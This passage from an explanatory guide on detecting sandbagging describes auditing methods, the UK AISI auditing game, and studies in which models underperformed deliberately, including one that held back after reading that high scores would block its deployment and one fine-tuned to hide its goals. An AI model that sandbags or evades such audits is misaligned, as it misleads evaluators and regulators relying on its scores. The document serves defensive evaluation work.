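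The measured increase also depends on the choice of baseline. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which covered an earlier account of the tests, gives a rate of 22.8% for code to run an industrial control system when the prompt named no sensitive group. If that figure comes from the same data, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points, about 1.1 standard errors, and mentioning an industrial control system accounted for the rest of the increase.

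CrowdStrike compared R1 with two Western open models, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. It published how often these models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt had no trigger words (16% for one of them, according to Uren), but not how often they did so with the Tibet prompt. Readers therefore can't compare the Tibet prompt's effect on R1 with its effect on the other models.

The evidence on refusals is stronger. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Before some of these refusals, R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, so it evidently had at least some of the knowledge it needed.

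CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow Chinese content rules may have given the model negative associations with certain names, which then affected its code. When the effects of narrow training spread to unrelated behaviour, researchers call it emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

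One of its results does fit the idea that the biases came from post-training. A smaller model, made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's responses, often showed even stronger biases than R1. Comparing that model with the original Llama on the same prompts would test the idea more directly.

An independent attempt to reproduce the finding failed. The researcher gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches:

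- 20 coding tasks run five times each, with an automated judge scoring the code from 1 to 5;
- the same approach with simpler yes-or-no judgements about vulnerabilities;
- general programming problems, to see whether R1 became worse at coding;
- 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test that checks code with conventional analysis software instead of a language model.

None produced a noticeable difference between sensitive and neutral prompts. R1 began refusing the programming problems only after the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

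The first attempt had little chance of finding the effect. About 85% of R1's code was rated vulnerable even without trigger words, far above CrowdStrike's 19%. Starting from 85%, the same shift in logits that CrowdStrike reported would raise the rate only to 90%, and a test with 100 responses per condition would detect that increase about one time in five. The last attempt is better evidence, though still not decisive, because 282 samples would detect the effect about two times in three at CrowdStrike's rates. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replicators had no security background.

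These results do not confirm the claim about insecure code. The refusals are more frequent than chance would explain, but they too seem to depend on how the prompt is worded.

### Side effect, open policy or concealed instruction

If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, R1's insecure code is a side effect that DeepSeek may not have known about. Some readers assumed it was intentional. US congressman Darin LaHood said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal". Uren thought the technical evidence didn't entirely justify that reading.

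Fable's biology filter was deliberate, but Anthropic announced it, and evaluators could count the refusals. Anthropic initially hid its limits on requests about developing advanced AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Fable would still respond to these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness in ways "not visible to the user". The methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal processing, according to thezvi. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism, it replaced the hidden limits within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

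The hidden limits are hard to classify. Anthropic had described them publicly in Fable's system card, but users could not tell when they applied. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping the people most willing to break its rules, which is different from misleading a safety test. Still, an outside evaluator who tested Fable's skill at AI research could have recorded a low score with no refusals to explain it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics raised this concern about benchmarking.

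A side effect, an announced filter and a hidden instruction could all produce the same 13-point shortfall in virology. Whether the shortfall is deliberate depends on what the developer knew and intended, and it may or may not mislead the people relying on the score, depending on what they have been told. A developer that has announced a filter can still deceive a regulator by presenting the filtered model's low score as proof that the model knows little virology.

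## Checking the method and following up a flagged gap

Before acting on a flagged gap, an auditor should know how often the test flags honest models and how often it catches a real shortfall. The auditor can estimate both from the reference models' saved answers alone.

### Testing the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take one reference model out of the set, along with any siblings, and treat it as the suspect.
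2. Fit the line to the remaining models, calculate the removed model's expected score and test its gap.
3. Put the model back and repeat with each of the others. Count every flag as a false alarm, since the auditor presumes that the reference models are honest.
4. Remove a model again, but change some of its correct virology answers to wrong ones before testing the gap. On a test of 400 questions, changing 20 answers lowers the score by 5 points.
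5. Repeat with every model and with larger shortfalls, and count how many the test catches.

The first three steps are a leave-one-out check. The last two are a seeded check, because the auditor plants a shortfall of known size. These are invented results for the twelve reference models in the worked example, with a 5% cutoff:

| Points removed from the honest model's score | Models flagged, out of 12 |
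|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 5 on virology | 2 |
| 10 on virology | 5 |
| 15 on virology | 8 |
| 20 on virology | 11 |
| 15 on virology and 15 on the control topics | 1 |

One false alarm among twelve models is no cause for concern. If the cutoff gives false alarms 5% of the time, as intended, the chance of at least one is 46%. The chance of three or more is only about 2%, so three would be a good reason to distrust the test. Twelve models are too few to confirm the 5% rate, though. Even if the test had flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 22%.

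The auditor can better estimate the false-alarm rate by treating each control topic in turn as the disputed one. Ten topics and twelve models give 120 tests, of which about six should be false alarms. The results aren't independent, and they are weak evidence about virology if developers treat it differently from other subjects, but they would show if the method often flags ordinary models.

The test detects 5 of 12 shortfalls of 10 points and 8 of 12 shortfalls of 15 points, so it would detect a 13-point shortfall like the one in the worked example about 60% of the time. The last row shows that the test does not detect models that lower all their scores together.

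The removed model must not influence any part of its own prediction. If the auditor chose the control topics because they correlated well with virology across all twelve models, they have to choose them again for each removed model, using only the models that remain. Otherwise the check will make the method look more accurate than it is.

The basic test uses only the total number of correct answers, so the auditor can change any of them. A person-fit check depends on the pattern of mistakes, so the auditor should test it with several patterns, such as mistakes on random questions, easy ones and hard ones.

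Comparing an honest and an altered version of the same model also avoids a mistake described in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. Detectors trained to tell deceptive text from honest text had learned to recognise the models instead of the deception. They caught 89% of underperformance in a test that mixed different models, but only 2% when each model was compared with itself answering honestly.

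A seeded check measures detection only for the kinds of shortfall the auditor thought of. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a similar limit in models it trained to recognise lies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

### The UK auditing game

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of a much harder check, in which one team tried to fool another. The first team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on at least one test, and three were honest. The second team, the auditors, had to say which models were underperforming and on which tests.

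In the first phase, the auditors could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. Taylor and colleagues report that the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

After the first phase, the auditors put the chance of underperformance above 90% for each of the three honest models. They also named one of the two underperforming models as the only one fit for release. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages probably overstate how sure the auditors were. In an easier trial round with different models, they did not accuse any of the three honest models.

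The black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, failed to detect a model that resembled a genuinely weaker one. Comparing scores is also a black-box test, and adding reference models won't expose a model that lowers all its scores together.

The other underperforming model held back only on hacking challenges, by 13 points. Comparing it with a good set of reference models could have revealed this. If ordinary models vary as much on hacking as they do on virology in the worked example, a test with a dozen reference models and 400 challenges would detect a shortfall of that size about 60% of the time. With the game's 78 challenges, the detection rate would be closer to 40%.

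The game didn't test this approach. The rules barred the auditors from comparing the five models' scores with one another and gave them only one trusted model for comparison, the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first team chose tic-tac-toe as one of the tests partly because the trusted model scored 97% on it, better than some much larger models. This meant that honest models could look suspicious by comparison.

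One of the honest models was a copy of the trusted model, padded to look larger with no change in what it could do. The auditors had expected the five models to be stronger than the trusted one, and they estimated a 95% chance that this copy was underperforming. Matching models by measured capability instead of apparent size would help prevent that mistake.

The two rounds together involved only ten models and one group of auditors, so Taylor and colleagues don't estimate detection rates. Their results show that determined opponents can defeat black-box tests, but not how often a comparison with many reference models would fail.

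### From a flag to a probability

The p-value of 0.028 in the worked example means that an ordinary model would fall at least this far below its expected score about 2.8% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model is 97% likely to be underperforming on purpose. To estimate that probability, the auditor also needs the detection rate and the prior, which is the probability of deliberate underperformance they would have given before seeing the gap.

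Suppose 2% of the models an auditor examines are deliberately underperforming, and the test catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models:

- 20 are underperforming, and the test flags 12 of them;
- 980 are not, and the test flags 49 of them.

The test flags 61 models, of which 12 are underperforming, so the probability that a flagged model is underperforming is 12 / 61, or about 20%. That is about ten times the prior, but about 80% of flagged models are still not underperforming.

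Suppose the auditor runs a follow-up test that gives a positive result for 60% of models that are underperforming and 10% of models that are not. About 7.2 of the 12 underperforming models and 4.9 of the 49 others would test positive. A positive result therefore raises the probability that a model is underperforming to 7.2 / 12.1, or about 60%.

The prior matters a great deal:

| Prior | After a flag | After a flag and a positive follow-up |
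|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 27% |
| 2% | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 57% | 89% |

Nobody knows the right prior, because nobody has measured how common deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) is. Some evidence supports a low one. *Propensities Please* tested 13 open-weight models in situations where they could misbehave, and found none that behaved well only because they thought someone was watching. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports no overt signs of sandbagging in the institute's recent tests of leading models. But finding no cases among 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, and skilled sandbagging might leave no overt signs.

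A model's situation can also raise the prior. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, asked Mistral Large to do as well as it could on school mathematics problems. The files it read included a warning that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well. The model underperformed, although nobody had told it to. An auditor might reasonably use a higher prior if the model could infer that a high score would have consequences, or if its developer would benefit from a low one.

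The false alarm rate may also be higher than 5%, because that figure applies to models that vary in the same ways as the reference models. If the suspect's developer filtered its training data and the reference models' developers did not, an innocent low score is more likely. With a false alarm rate of 15%, the probability after a flag would be about 8% instead of 20%.

The calculation also treats all flags alike, although a gap just beyond the cutoff is weaker evidence than a very large one. The 20% figure is therefore somewhat too high for the gap in the worked example.

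Multiplying the evidence in this way works only if the follow-up result doesn't share an innocent cause with the gap. Suppose a filter blocks many formally worded virology questions but lets casual ones through. It would create both the original gap and a difference between the two wordings, so the auditor would count the filter's effect twice.

### Training on correct examples

The auditor can get evidence that doesn't depend on reference models by changing the suspect model or the questions and testing again. If the auditor can train a copy of the model, they can train it on one correctly answered virology question and test it on the others. A single example can't teach a model virology, so if the score rises sharply, the model must already have had much of the knowledge. That rules out missing training data as the main cause.

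In the auditing game, training on one correct example from the affected test restored the scores of both underperforming models. The auditors had time to catch only one of them this way, and Taylor and colleagues confirmed the result for the other after the game. That model's score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 points, although it had been underperforming by only 13, so the size of a rise can greatly overstate the original shortfall.

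Honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science, and the auditors continued to suspect it. The trusted model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The 13-point rise that would close the gap in the worked example is therefore not much more than an honest model might gain.

To check whether the gap reflects a general lack of practice with the test, the auditor can train separate copies of the model, each on one example from a different control topic. If virology rises by 13 points after one example and the controls typically rise by 2, that explanation is unlikely. The result doesn't establish intent, because one example might also reverse some refusals and some kinds of unlearning.

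The example has to come from the disputed topic. Training on other tests raised the scores of the model that underperformed broadly, but not those of the model that held back only on hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore either model's scores.

Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. Removal may be enough for a safety decision, because the developer can plan around the restored score. But a model with its own reasons to hold back might resist removal more than the models in the game did, since it could answer well during training and underperform again later.

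### Formal and casual wording

An auditor without training access can ask each virology question twice, once as an examiner would write it and once as someone might type it to a chatbot, keeping the facts and the correct answer the same. A model that does much better on the casual version has the knowledge, so missing training data can't explain its low score on the formal one. An error in the answer key can't explain the difference either, because both versions use the same key.

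Formal wording may make any question harder, so the auditor should reword the control questions formally too. If formal wording lowers the model's score by 12 points on virology and 1 point on the controls, unfamiliarity with exam questions is a poor explanation. A filter that reacts to technical language about viruses could still explain the drop, so the auditor should compare the refusal rates for the two versions.

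The Kimi K2.6 experiment in *Propensities Please* changed the stated purpose of the questions instead of their style. The researchers prompted the model to hide its goals. Before fine-tuning, it underperformed on 43% of the questions in the dangerous-capability condition and on none in the plain condition, and it often doubted the stated purpose. After the researchers fine-tuned it on documents that made the purpose more believable, the 43% rose to 96%.

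That increase shows why a negative result can't prove that a model is honest. A model may score the same on both versions because it is honest, because it recognises both as tests, or because it doesn't believe that either has consequences.

*Same Question, Different Lies* describes cross-context consistency, a method that asks each question in several ways and looks for inconsistent answers. A model that doesn't know the answer tends to be wrong in the same way each time, while one that is pretending has to choose how to fail, and its choices vary. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, this kind of check caught 67% of underperformance with a false alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, a positive result would be about 13 times as likely from an underperforming model as from one that isn't. The factor of six used above is lower because the method may work less well on a real suspect than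 in research tests.

Changing the order of the answer options takes even less effort. When Cacioli told Llama-3-8B to underperform and shuffled the options, it answered 72% of questions correctly if the right answer was option E and 4% if it was option A. Ignorance of the subject wouldn't produce such a large difference. But Cacioli saw this pattern in only one small model, and nobody knows how often honest models would show it.

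### Small random changes to the weights

An auditor with a copy of the model's weights can add small random numbers to them. These changes carry no information about virology and would normally make the model slightly worse. If its score rises instead, the changes may have disrupted whatever was lowering it.

Tice and colleagues increased the strength of the changes in 100 small steps and tested the model at each one. They did this with five sets of random numbers, then divided the best score by the original score. The ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for underperforming ones.

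They also trained a simple classifier on these ratios and tested it on one held-out model at a time, with 96.2% accuracy. But three of the models were versions of Microsoft's Phi-3, so when one of them was held out, the classifier had still been trained on the other two.

The method was much less reliable on the models from the 2025 auditing game. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game and found an average ratio of 1.094 on tests where a model was underperforming and 1.038 where it was not. At those ratios, a model that starts at 55% would rise to about 60% if it was underperforming and 57% if it was not. Individual results varied by more than the difference between the averages. Most of the underperforming models in the 2024 work had been prompted to do badly, and that kind of underperformance may be easier to disrupt.

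Taking the best of hundreds of scores also favours lucky results, so even an honest model will usually appear to improve a little. The auditor can correct for this by testing the best altered version on new virology questions. A large improvement that persists on the new questions rules out missing training data and makes lack of practice with the format unlikely, because random changes can't teach the model anything. But random changes might weaken a learned refusal or undo shallow unlearning, so those explanations remain possible.

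### Confessions and scores below chance

Asking a model whether it is underperforming gives much weaker evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely answered yes to three and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to six, while three other models made no false confessions. In the auditing game, the underperforming models were no more likely to incriminate themselves than the honest ones.

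A score well below chance would be strong evidence that a model is avoiding right answers, but such scores are rare. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, three models told to underperform in four subjects never scored significantly below chance. Two of them did when told to choose the least likely answer, with scores as low as 2.4% on questions with ten options. Those two could avoid right answers, but a general instruction to do badly did not make them do it.

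### What the audit report should state

Readers of an audit report need enough detail to repeat the comparison and to judge which explanations remain. The report should include:

- the reference models, the number of families they come from, how the auditor chose them and any that the auditor removed;
- the control topics, the number of questions and the source of the virology questions;
- the settings, including model versions, test dates, prompts, language, temperature, reasoning budget and whether safeguards were on;
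- the observed score, the expected score and its prediction interval, with the refusal rate reported separately;
- the number of topics examined, including those with no gap, and any correction for testing several;
- the false alarms and detections from the leave-one-out and seeded checks;
- each innocent explanation the auditor considered, the evidence against it, and whether it remains possible.

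If the report gives a probability of deliberate underperformance, it should state the prior and the assumed error rates so that readers can substitute their own.

For the worked example, with invented follow-up results, the main finding might read:

> The model scored 55% on 400 virology questions. Twelve reference models from twelve families gave an expected score of 68%, with a 95% prediction interval of 54.5% to 79.5%. Virology was the only topic examined, and the gap was significant at the 5% cutoff chosen in advance (one-sided p = 0.028). The same test flagged one of the twelve reference models and detected eight of twelve planted 15-point shortfalls. The model refused no questions. Training on one correct example raised its virology score by 13 points, while similar training raised its control scores by 2, so missing training data and lack of practice with the format are unlikely to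 explain most of the gap. The developer did not provide the base model or its post-training records. The gap could still come from shallow unlearning, some other side effect of post-training, or deliberate underperformance. Safety decisions should assume a virology score of at least 68%.
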